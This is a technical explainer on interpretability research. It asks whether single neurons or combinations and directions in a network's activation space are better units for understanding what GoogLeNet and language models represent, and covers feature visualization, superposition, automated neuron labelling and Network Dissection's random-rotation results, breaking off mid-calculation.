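# Combining and interpolating between neurons to find interpretable directions in a neural network

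## What are neurons, channels and directions, and how can one see what they respond to?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through layers of small computing units called neurons. Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens in between, such as which property of the photograph makes a particular neuron's value rise. But a single neuron may not be the right thing to study. One can also take several neurons in a layer, give each a weight, add up the weighted values, and study what makes this sum rise. Researchers call such a set of weights a direction, because it points somewhere in a space that has one axis for each neuron. One can also interpolate between two neurons by gradually shifting the weight from one to the other and looking at what changes. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017)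 tried both on a network that classifies photographs, and asked whether directions in general are as easy to interpret as single neurons.

### Neurons and channels

Their network was GoogLeNet, which many later papers call InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* and built it for that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, some as similar as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with adjustable weights. Its training set had about 1.2 million labelled images. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's answer with the label, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. The labels specify only the final answer, not what the middle layers should compute, so researchers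 have to examine those layers after training to find out what they do.

A neuron in GoogLeNet multiplies the values in a small patch of the previous layer by a set of weights, called a filter, and adds up the products and a constant. Its output, called its activation, is this total if positive and zero otherwise. GoogLeNet consists almost entirely of convolutional layers, which apply each filter at every position of a grid that covers the image. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, and they respond to the same pattern in different places. The layer mixed4d, about two thirds of the way through the network, has 528 channels and a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so it has 196 neurons per channel and 103,488 in total.

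Strictly, a neuron is one channel at one position, but the literature also uses "neuron" for a whole channel. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, count 1,056 channels in the network's first five layers and call them neurons. A label such as "mixed4a, unit 6" also refers to a channel.

### Activation space

Suppose a layer had only two neurons, and an image gave them the activations 3 and 4. One can write the pair as a vector, **a** = (3, 4), and plot it as a point on a plane with one axis for each neuron. This plane is the layer's activation space. Every image has a point in it, and two images share a point if they produce the same activations. A layer with 528 channels needs 528 axes (taking the activations at one position of the grid), which is too many to draw, but the arithmetic is the same.

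A direction is a list of weights, **v** = (v₁, v₂), and an image's score along it is the dot product of the two vectors:

**a** · **v** = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂

Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the image scores 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Along the direction (1, 0), it scores 3, which is the activation of the first neuron. So a single neuron is also a direction, with all its weight on one axis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls this a basis direction, and defines a direction in general as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. Any method that needs only a neuron's activation therefore also works for an arbitrary direction, using the dot product instead of the activation.

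The length of a vector follows from Pythagoras: |**a**| = √(a₁² + a₂²), which for (3, 4) is 5. Both directions above have length 1. It is convenient to keep them so, since otherwise one could raise every score just by writing larger weights. The dot product also has a geometric reading, in which θ is the angle between the two vectors:

**a** · **v** = |**a**| |**v**| cos θ

Dividing the dot product of two vectors by their lengths gives cos θ, which is called the cosine similarity. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The image at (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 5 / (5 × 1) = 1 with (0.6, 0.8), because it lies along that direction. Its cosine similarity with (1, 0) is 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

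The two measures can rank images differently. An image with activations (10, 0) has a dot product of 6 with the direction (0.6, 0.8), higher than the first image's 5, even though the second neuron doesn't fire and the cosine similarity is only 0.6. One neuron firing very strongly can produce a high dot product, but cosine similarity is high only when the activations are in roughly the same proportions as the direction's weights. GoogLeNet's activations are never negative, but a direction's weights can be, and a neuron with a negative weight lowers the dot product when it fires.

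### Dataset examples and optimised images

The simplest way to see what a unit responds to is to run the network on a large collection of images, record the unit's activation for each, and look at the images with the highest activations. These images are called dataset examples. One can also look at images that activate the unit moderately or not at all.

The alternative is to make an image for the purpose. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this approach, which its early users called activation maximisation; feature visualisation is now the more common name. It relies on the fact that the network is differentiable with respect to its input: for each pixel, one can calculate how much a slight change in its value would raise or lower the unit's activation. These derivatives together form the gradient. One starts from random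 noise, changes all the pixels a little in the direction of the gradient, calculates the gradient again for the new image, and repeats. With I for the image, f for the score to be raised and η for the size of a step, each round of this gradient ascent is

I ← I + η ∇f(I)

Training uses the same kind of derivative, but to change the weights instead of the image.

The score f is the objective. If A[x, y, z] is the activation of channel z at position (x, y) of a layer whose grid has H rows and W columns, the neuron objective and the channel objective are

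f_neuron(I) = A[x, y, z]

f_channel(I) = (1 / HW) Σ A[x, y, z], summed over all positions (x, y)

The software library Lucent uses this average as its channel objective, according to its manual page, *Native Objectives*. Its neuron objective uses the neuron at the centre of the grid unless the user picks another. A pattern raises the channel score wherever it appears, so the image fills up with copies of it. The neuron score depends only on the patch that feeds into that one position, so one would expect a single copy. *Feature Visualization* mostly shows channel images. In early layers, each neuron depends on such a small patch that the channel image is a tiling of tiny textures, but from layer 4c on, the neuron objective is often more helpful, according to the paper's appendix.

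### Why the plain method gives noise

Gradient ascent alone produces an image that excites the unit strongly but looks like static, full of fine patterns in which colour and brightness jump from one pixel to the next. Researchers call such patterns high-frequency. They arise partly because the input can vary in so many ways. An input to GoogLeNet consists of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) points out that the set of all possible images is so vast that many of them satisfy the objective without being recognisable. Such images were not in the network's training data. They are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with slight alterations that make a classifier go wrong.

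Another part of the explanation is how the network is built. Some layers move their filters more than one pixel at a time, or pool neighbouring values into one, so some pixels influence the layers above more than their neighbours do. The gradient calculated backwards through such a layer has a checkerboard pattern, and each step of the ascent adds a little of it to the image. *Feature Visualization* describes this part as important but adds that a full explanation is lacking.

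The usual remedies narrow the search to images with a more natural structure. One is to shift, rescale and rotate the image at random before each step. Noise that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image moves, but an eye or a wheel does not, so only patterns that survive these changes build up. In the 2017 recipe, the optimiser took 2,560 steps, and each step shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by at most 5 per cent, rotated it by at most 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The other remedy is to have the optimiser adjust the strengths of waves (the image's Fourier components), from broad gradations of light to fine ripples, instead of pixel values. The waves are scaled so that all frequencies carry equal energy, which makes a step of a given size alter broad shapes more than fine grain. Colours need similar treatment, because red, green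 and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured this correlation in the training images and replaced the three colours with three axes that vary independently.

Changing the description of the image doesn't change the objective, but it does change which of the many possible solutions the ascent reaches, and how fast. In 2017 it was unclear whether the new description did more than speed up the ascent. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew, which suggests that the benefit was only speed, but the new description also seemed to reduce noise when no other remedy was used. Older methods reduce noise directly, by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image slightly at each step, but they also weaken real edges. The most extreme option is to use a generative model trained on photographs to make the images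 realistic. This gives the most lifelike results, but makes it hard to tell what the studied network contributed and what the generative model did.

Researchers still use the 2017 remedies. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies random rotation, scaling and cropping when it optimises images for directions that represent concepts such as "car" or "horse", and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses jitter, rotation and scaling with diffusion models, which generate images. Fewer papers measure how much such restrictions matter. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) does so in a model of the brain's responses, where the target was the region that responds to faces. When the optimiser worked at full resolution from the start, the target's activation was 3.59 times the average of the other regions. When it began with a 64-pixel image and moved up to 256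 pixels in stages, the ratio was 13.33. This result covers one target in one model, and the ratio measures how selectively the image excites the region, not how well a person can interpret the image.

With these remedies, people can recognise things in the pictures made for GoogLeNet's channels. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows every channel from layer 3a to layer 5b. The pictures for layer 3a show small textures. Layer 4a already has channels for bookshelves and dogs' eyes, and 4c has channels for wheels, palm trees and dogs on leashes. In 5b, the last layer shown, the pictures are mostly nonsensical collages, and the channels no longer seem to match particular ideas. How easy a channel is to interpret therefore depends on its layer as well as on the method.

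### What each kind of picture leaves out

Photographs contain things that merely occur together, and dataset examples cannot separate them. The photographs that most excite unit 6 of mixed4a show baseballs, but the optimised image shows stripes, so the stitching on the ball seems to matter more than the ball. Koop (2021), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces this pair from the 2017 article with three others of the same sort: animal faces that come down to snouts, clouds that come down to fluffiness, and buildings where the unit may be responding to the sky. An optimised image does better here because, as Olah and colleagues argue, everything in it is there because it made the neuron fire more. That establishes a causal link. It does not establish that the neuron meets such things in practice, or that nothing else excites it, and for both of those one has to go back to real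 images. (How far the pictures help people to predict a network's behaviour is a further matter, and a disputed one.)

A single optimised image shows only one extreme way of exciting the unit, and starting again from different noise does not reliably produce another. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding by Erhan's group that different random starts usually led to the same final image. But a unit for "bell pepper" has to respond to red, green and yellow peppers, whole or cut open, and one for "grocery store" to rows of produce as well as to a shopfront. Nguyen and colleagues call these the unit's facets. They took the roughly 1,300 training images of a class and sorted them into ten clusters by the activations they caused high up in the network. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started the optimisation from that average instead of from noise. The ten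 starts gave ten recognisably different pictures. The network labelled one of the pictures made for the "grocery store" unit "custard apple" and another "fig", with "grocery store" in second place. Because the method takes its starting points from the dataset, it is likely to miss any facet that the dataset lacks.

*Feature Visualization* describes a simpler method that optimises several images at once and adds a term to the objective to reward differences between them. For unit 143 of mixed4a, optimising without this term produces something like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. The varied set includes images without eyes, but they share the texture of fur. Dataset examples support the idea that the unit responds to this texture, and include a spoon that activates it because its colour and texture resemble dog fur. The added term can also introduce unrelated features, such as stray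 eyes.

Fur with and without eyes is a single idea, and so are the several kinds of ball that appear for unit 9 of mixed5a. But for unit 55 of mixed4e, the same procedure produces cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Cats and cars don't seem to share a property that would explain this. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

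## Why is inspecting neurons one at a time not enough in a large network?

There are two separate reasons to look beyond single neurons, though people often confuse them. First, neurons work in combination, and there are far too many combinations to inspect, even if every neuron in a layer has a clear meaning. Second, a neuron such as unit 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, may not correspond to any single property of an image, however long one studies it. Faster inspection helps only with the first problem. The second could be severe even in a network of ten neurons, which has few combinations to inspect, and absent from a huge network whose neurons are all clear.

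### Too many combinations

Someone who spent ten seconds on the picture of each of the 528 channels in mixed4d would finish in about an hour and a half. But the layer has 528 × 527 / 2 = 139,128 pairs of channels, which would take about ten 40-hour weeks, and 24,393,776 triples, which would take more than 30 years at the same pace. These counts assume that the channels in a combination have equal weights. With unequal weights, a single pair gives a whole range of directions.

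Whole networks are much larger. The layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list for GoogLeNet add up to about 5,500 channels from 3a to 5b, or about 1.2 million neurons if one counts every position. In language models, most of this research concerns the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block in each layer, which computes its neurons' activations for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, counts 24 × 6,144 = 147,456 neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for computer code. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024 that researchers still use for much of this work, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Each layer has about 103 million pairs of neurons.

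There are too many combinations to inspect them all, but a well-chosen subset could be enough, since most pairs may never matter. Choosing that subset requires some method, and *Feature Visualization* acknowledged in 2017 having almost no idea how to select meaningful directions. It also noted that looking at a few directions together is only a start, because hundreds of them interact in a real network.

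### Labelling neurons automatically

If people are too slow to inspect every neuron, a computer might be able to do it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read excerpts of text with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the activations, and the explanation was scored by how closely the predictions matched the real ones.

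OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. This was partly because of how the labels were written, since scores rose with more capable models and people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. But OpenAI also suggested that a neuron might respond to many distinct concepts, or to one that people have no word for. A low score could therefore mean either that the label is bad or that the neuron has no good short label.

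A label with a high score can still be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same labels more strictly, checking whether each neuron fires on all the texts that fit its label and on no others, and whether changing the neuron's activation changes how the model handles the concept. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

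Newer methods can assign several meanings to one neuron. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use one language-model agent to list everything that might excite a neuron, a second to break the list into single conditions, and a third to group similar conditions. A fourth agent then rewrites each group's description up to five times, guided by how well it predicts the activations. In the layers they studied, this gave an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The counts depend on how finely the agents divide the conditions, so I would not attribute the gap between models to the neurons alone. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.1, to between 0.39 and 0.66. A correlation of 0.5 is usually read as leaving three quarters of the variation unexplained.

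*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron into components without running any text through the model. A neuron in an MLP block has a vector of weights that determines what it adds to the model's running state when it fires. Multiplying this vector by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, which shows which words the neuron makes more or less likely. If a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest have scores near zero, the neuron probably has one clear meaning. A statistic called kurtosis measures how strongly the scores follow this pattern. ROTATE turns the weight vector to raise the kurtosis, with a penalty for straying from the original vector. It then hides the tokens that stood out and repeats the process, for 50 rounds in all. Each round gives one component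 of the neuron, called a vocabulary channel, which is unrelated to the channels of an image network.

Researchers tested this on 100 random neurons from each of four layers, two in Llama and two in Gemma. A language model described each component and wrote texts that did and did not fit the description. The neuron fired significantly more strongly on the fitting texts in 46 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with a random baseline of 17 to 25 per cent. In direct comparisons, labels that combined the descriptions of all the components won two to three times as often as older kinds of label.

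OpenAI's labels described only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the output. *ADAG* (2026) asks a language model to describe both. One prompt contains texts on which the neuron fires, and another contains possible next words, each scored from −10 to 10 by how much the neuron promotes or suppresses it.

Automation has gone a long way towards making it practical to label every neuron in a large network, but not every combination of neurons. A system that labels 300,000 neurons would still have 103 million pairs to label in one layer of Llama. Automation also doesn't make a neuron that responds to several unrelated things a good unit of explanation. A label such as "cats, foxes and car bodies" can be accurate, but someone who sees the neuron fire still doesn't know which of the three is in the picture. ROTATE improves its labels by splitting the neuron into several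 directions, which is consistent with the neuron being the wrong unit.

### Why one neuron can respond to both cats and cars

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic only if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and changing these activations affects the model's behaviour for both. The pictures for unit 55 support the first condition by showing that cats and cars both excite the unit, but they don't show that later layers use it to recognise both.

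The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a cat. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied superposition in tiny networks that had to compress a list of artificial features into fewer neurons and then rebuild the list. A case with three features and two neurons shows how superposition works.

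Suppose the features are "cat", "car" and "palm tree". If each had an axis to itself, the two neurons would have room for only two of them. But the network can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

cat = (0.87, 0.5)

car = (−0.87, 0.5)

palm tree = (0, −1)

An image with only a cat lies at the point (0.87, 0.5). The next step takes the dot product of this point with each direction to find out what is in the image. The score for "cat" is 1, and the other two scores should be 0, but they are cos 120° = −0.5. This unwanted contribution from one feature to another's score is called interference.

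Here it does no harm, because it is negative. Like a GoogLeNet neuron, the network replaces negative totals with zero. This rule is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), and it turns the scores 1, −0.5 and −0.5 into 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. With several features at once, the result is worse:

| Features in the image | Point | Scores for cat, car, palm tree | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
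| Cat | (0.87, 0.5) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With a cat and a car, both come out at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel out and nothing is left.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each is present in 5 per cent of images, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.7 per cent of images. A network that gave "cat" and "car" an axis each would never make these errors, but it would miss the palm tree in the 5 per cent of images that have one. If each feature were present in half of all images, two or more would occur together half of the time, and the errors would be frequent. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks packed in extra features when the features were sparse, meaning rarely present.

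In a larger space, the directions interfere less. Two random directions in a space with 528 axes typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in size (1/√528), compared with 0.5 here. But interference from many features adds up, so sparsity matters in large layers too. If 100 other features were active at full strength, their contributions would partly cancel because they vary in sign, but the total would still typically be about 0.4 in size.

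To a researcher who looked only at the second neuron, it would look like a smaller version of unit 55, because its value is 0.5 for both a cat and a car. The first neuron has no clean meaning either, since a cat raises it and a car lowers it. But the combination 0.87 × (first neuron) + 0.5 × (second neuron) is positive for a cat alone and negative for a car or a palm tree alone. If real networks work like this, combining neurons can recover a meaning that neither neuron has alone.

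Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but finding them doesn't prove it. The survey cites Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own. Unit 55's mixture of cats and cars therefore shows that a single neuron can be a poor unit of analysis, but not that the layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

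### Are features directions?

The example took for granted that each feature has a direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis. According to Barez and colleagues, it involves two claims about a feature's direction. The dot product of the direction with an input's activations measures roughly how strongly the feature is present, and adding the direction to the activations changes the model's behaviour accordingly. In the weak form of the hypothesis, some features are like this. In the strong form, all of them are, and one can write any activation vector approximately as a sum

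**a** ≈ α₁**f**₁ + α₂**f**₂ + α₃**f**₃ + …

in which each **f** is the direction of a feature and each α is the feature's strength in the input at hand.

If only the weak form is true, combining neurons is reasonable to try and will work for some concepts. But a failed search would be little evidence that the network lacks a concept, because the network might represent it in another way. If the strong form is true, a complete list of feature directions would account for everything the layer represents, and every mixed neuron would be a sum of entries on that list. Researchers would need to find the list to understand the layer.

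Even the strong form doesn't imply that every direction means something. The plane in the example has infinitely many directions and only three features, so almost any direction chosen at random would be a mixture of them. A direction that works also may not be the only one for its concept. Barez and colleagues warn that this may be true of a direction that makes language models more or less likely to refuse a request, since the same concept may have other representations that nobody has found.

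The evidence favours the weak form. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a single direction can change what a model writes. But the strong form has counterexamples, such as features that lie on curves. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings and not a general law.

Individual neurons are still special directions in some parts of a network. In GoogLeNet, and in the MLP blocks of language models, a nonlinear function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes would change its results. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. With a privileged basis, there is more reason to expect features to line up with single neurons, though superposition may work against this. In other parts of a language model, such as the running state that passes from layer to layer, no operation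 singles out the axes in this way, so there is less reason to expect a single axis to match a feature.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Many researchers now train a second network, most often a sparse autoencoder, to find useful directions. Wilam argues that this addressed real faults in the older practice of reading neurons directly, but lost some of its advantages. Direct reading needs no second network, so it is clear which network a finding belongs to. It examines actual parts of the model, which researchers can switch off to see what they do. They can also repeat the reading at another stage of the model's training and compare the results. Three papers from 2026 test how much researchers can learn this way.

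Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for the clearest neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. "Grandmother cell" is a term from neuroscience for a neuron that responds to a single concept. Their tables described emergency patients, and the concepts were diagnosis codes. For each code, they ranked the model's 2,304 neurons by how much information the activation gives about whether a patient has the diagnosis. A neuron's surprisal for a code is −log p, where p is the share of neurons that rank at least as high. Its selectivity for the code is then

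selectivity = surprisal for this code / sum of its surprisals for all codes

A neuron tied to only one code would have a selectivity of 1. Most neurons scored poorly on both selectivity and surprisal. The neurons with the best balance of the two had selectivities of 0.73, 0.62, 0.53 and 0.30 in the four prediction tasks, and only the first two were statistically significant. The neuron at 0.73 was associated with congenital malformations. Surprisal alone is weak evidence because it depends only on rank. The top-ranked neuron for a code gets the maximum of log 2,304 = 7.74, however weak the link. Testing fewer concepts also tends to raise selectivity. The search found some neurons worth interpreting, but no grandmother cells.

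*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results more favourable to individual neurons. Arora and colleagues tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose the right verb form, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They estimated each neuron's contribution, kept the neurons with the highest estimates and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost perfectly, roughly as few as with sparse autoencoder features. They needed about 100 times as many units when they used the output of the MLP blocks, where the neurons' values are already mixed together. They suspect this is because the neurons form a privileged basis and the outputs do not.

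They also found one neuron with a clear effect of its own. They gave the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23 by factors between 0 and 2. For most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". But for the whole Dallas question, the method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 of them by hand and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", before testing what each group does. They say that such circuits have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways of grouping them.

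Wilam's study measures how strongly each neuron in OpenCoder-1.5B responds to elements of Python code, such as the "for" loop. One set of prompts contains real loops, and another uses the word "for" in a different role, such as inside a comment. Wilam divides each neuron's activations by how much that neuron varies on ordinary code, then subtracts the average for the second set from the average for the first. Wilam calls the resulting list of numbers, one per neuron, a calibrated concept profile. The profiles hardly changed when they were recomputed with a new sample of prompts, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986 between the two versions.

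To test whether these neurons matter, Wilam set the 5 per cent with the highest values for an element (7,373 neurons) to zero. This was possible for 16 elements of Python, at places where the grammar fixes the next token. Zeroing these neurons raised the model's prediction error by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing equally many random neurons, which made the correct token about a third less probable. The error rose more than with random neurons for 14 of the 16 elements. For "try" the difference was 5.95 nats, which reduced the correct token's probability by a factor of nearly 400. The study covers one model and one programming language, and the method can test only concepts that somebody has already named.

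In Wilam, the neurons for the "for" loop are spread over all 24 layers, and many also belong to other elements. The results don't require single neurons to have clear meanings, and Wilam takes no side on whether neurons or learned features are the better unit. The loop's profile is a list of weights over neurons, which makes it a direction. Wilam notes that this direction, once corrected for how the neurons vary together, is the one a common type of linear classifier would use to detect the loop.

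## Are random directions as interpretable as single neurons?

Unlike Wilam's profile for the "for" loop, a random direction isn't constructed for a purpose, which makes it a good comparison for single neurons. Suppose the photographs that most activate a neuron all show dogs. If the photographs that most activate a random mixture of the layer's neurons also form a coherent set, then the coherence is a property of the layer rather than the neuron, and researchers have no special reason to look at single neurons. If random mixtures do worse, something distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions.

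To draw a random direction in a layer with 256 neurons, one can draw 256 weights from a normal distribution and divide each by the length of the vector they form. Every direction is then equally likely.

### A comparison by eye

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared single neurons with random directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), a year before GoogLeNet. They wrote φ(x) for the activation vector that an image x produces in a layer, and **e**ᵢ for the basis direction of neuron i. They looked for the images with the highest φ(x) · **e**ᵢ, which are the neuron's dataset examples, and did the same for random directions **v** using φ(x) · **v**. None of the images had been used to train the networks.

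Szegedy and colleagues began with a small convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The top images for one neuron were a mixture of 0s, 5s and 6s, which the caption describes as sharing a round lower stroke. The top images for one random direction were 2s with a loop at the lower left. They then repeated the comparison on AlexNet, an older image classifier with five convolutional layers, using ImageNet's validation images. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. They concluded that the information about meaning lies in the activation space as a whole, and that the neuron axes are no better than random ones for inspecting it.

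The evidence for this is a few rows of pictures. The paper doesn't report how many directions gave coherent rows, and nobody rated the rows without knowing whether they came from a neuron or a random direction. Some captions are also broad enough to fit many rows of digits. The caption for one MNIST neuron is "sensitive to upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction has a similar caption with an "or" in it.

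### Counting the concepts that a layer detects

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the judgement by eye with a count. They needed a large set of images in which people had already marked where each concept appears, so they merged five existing datasets into one, called Broden. It covers scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden has 1,197 concepts in total, though the numbers listed for the six categories add up to 1,376, presumably because some concepts belong to more than one category.

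The method treats each channel as if it were a program for marking one concept in an image, and measures how well it does:

1. Run the network on all the images and record the channel's activation at every position of its grid.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of these positions.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the regions above the threshold.
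4. Compare the marked regions M with the regions L that people labelled with a concept, for every concept in turn.

The score for the comparison is called intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, the denominator is the number in at least one, and both are summed over the images that have a label of the relevant category. If a channel marks 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 2,000, and 200 are in both, the IoU is 200 / 2,800, or about 0.07. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If a channel exceeds this threshold for several concepts, only the one with the highest IoU counts. The layer's score is the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

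The cut-off is lenient. If the two regions are the same size, they pass when about 8 per cent of each overlaps. That is still far above chance, because a channel that marked 0.5 per cent of all pixels at random would cover only about 0.5 per cent of any concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

They also had people check the labels. Raters saw 15 image patches that strongly excited a channel and decided whether a word or phrase described most of them. In conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 channels had an interpretation that raters accepted. For these channels, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, partly because Broden has few labels for simple patterns. The count is therefore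 most trustworthy in conv5, where they tested random directions.

### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues used an AlexNet trained to classify photographs of 205 kinds of places, such as kitchens and coasts. They drew a random rotation Q of conv5's activation space instead of separate random directions. The rotation replaces the 256 neuron axes with 256 new axes of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Each new value is the dot product of the old activations with one of these axes, so it is a random weighted sum of all 256 channels.

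A rotation in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Take the new axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the image with activations (3, 4) from the earlier example:

first new value = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

second new value = −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0

The image has moved from (3, 4) to (5, 0), but its distance from the origin is still 5. A rotation also keeps the distance between any two images the same, so the layer groups them as before.

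The randomly rotated axes detected 80 per cent fewer concepts than the neurons. If interpretable directions were equally common everywhere in the space, the rotated axes should have detected about as many concepts, though perhaps different ones. Bau and colleagues concluded that the match between neurons and concepts is unusual, and that training leads the network to a special set of axes.

They also rotated the space part of the way. In two dimensions, if Q is a turn of 60 degrees, half of Q is a turn of 30 degrees. In 256 dimensions, a rotation breaks down into turns in 128 separate planes, each by its own angle, and the partial rotation Q^α makes a fraction α of each turn. It leaves the neuron axes unchanged at α = 0, reaches the full rotation at α = 1, and takes the shortest path between them. The number of detected concepts fell as α increased.

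A gradual decline makes sense because a partly rotated axis still resembles its original neuron. For a typical random rotation in 256 dimensions, an axis has an average weight of about 0.90 on its original neuron a quarter of the way through the rotation, 0.64 halfway and 0.30 after three quarters. At the end, its weight on that neuron is no larger than on any other. The count therefore falls as other neurons are mixed in, as one would expect if the concepts were tied to individual neurons.

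Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both networks, and it fell further in the places network, which had more to begin with. The 80 per cent drop was therefore not specific to one random rotation or to training on places.

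The drop in the score doesn't show that four out of five random directions are meaningless. The score leaves out any concept that is missing from Broden, for neurons and random directions alike. It also counts each concept only once, so if 20 random directions all detected the sky, they would add one to the total. The drop could therefore come partly from repetition.

### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter

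One might expect a layer with 80 per cent fewer concept detectors to be worse at its job. But the rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. Let f be the part of the network up to conv5 and g the rest, so that the output for an image x is g(f(x)). The rotated activations are r = Qf(x). Turning them back requires the transpose Qᵀ, which is the same table of numbers with rows and columns swapped. One can therefore define a new upper part of the network as

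g′(r) = g(Qᵀr)

and for every image

g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

In the two-dimensional example, Qᵀ maps (5, 0) back to (0.6 × 5, 0.8 × 5) = (3, 4). The new network gives the same output as the old one for every image, so it has the same accuracy, but its conv5 has far fewer axes that match a concept.

This proof supplies the correction Qᵀ by hand, but Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to use rotated activations by itself. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3 per cent, then reset and retrained its three upper layers. Accuracy rose to 51.9 per cent with the original activations and 51.7 per cent with rotated ones, so the upper layers learned almost as well without the original neuron axes.

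A network's accuracy therefore doesn't indicate which axes a person should look at, and finding interpretable neurons doesn't show that the network needs them to be interpretable. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations and speeds up training, greatly reduced the number of concept detectors while accuracy stayed about the same. They suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training, but they did not test this.

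### Why the top images can look alike anyway

The two results can both be true because a direction can pass the first test and fail the second. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a handful of top-ranked images. Bau and colleagues took the top 0.5 per cent of all positions in tens of thousands of images, and required the marked regions to coincide with a concept.

The weights of a random direction show why it is unlikely to match a single neuron's concept. The squares of the 256 weights add up to 1, so a typical weight has a size of √(1/256) = 1/16. Suppose that the activations vary independently, each with the same standard deviation σ. The other 255 neurons together then give the score a standard deviation of

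√(255 × (1/16)²) × σ ≈ σ

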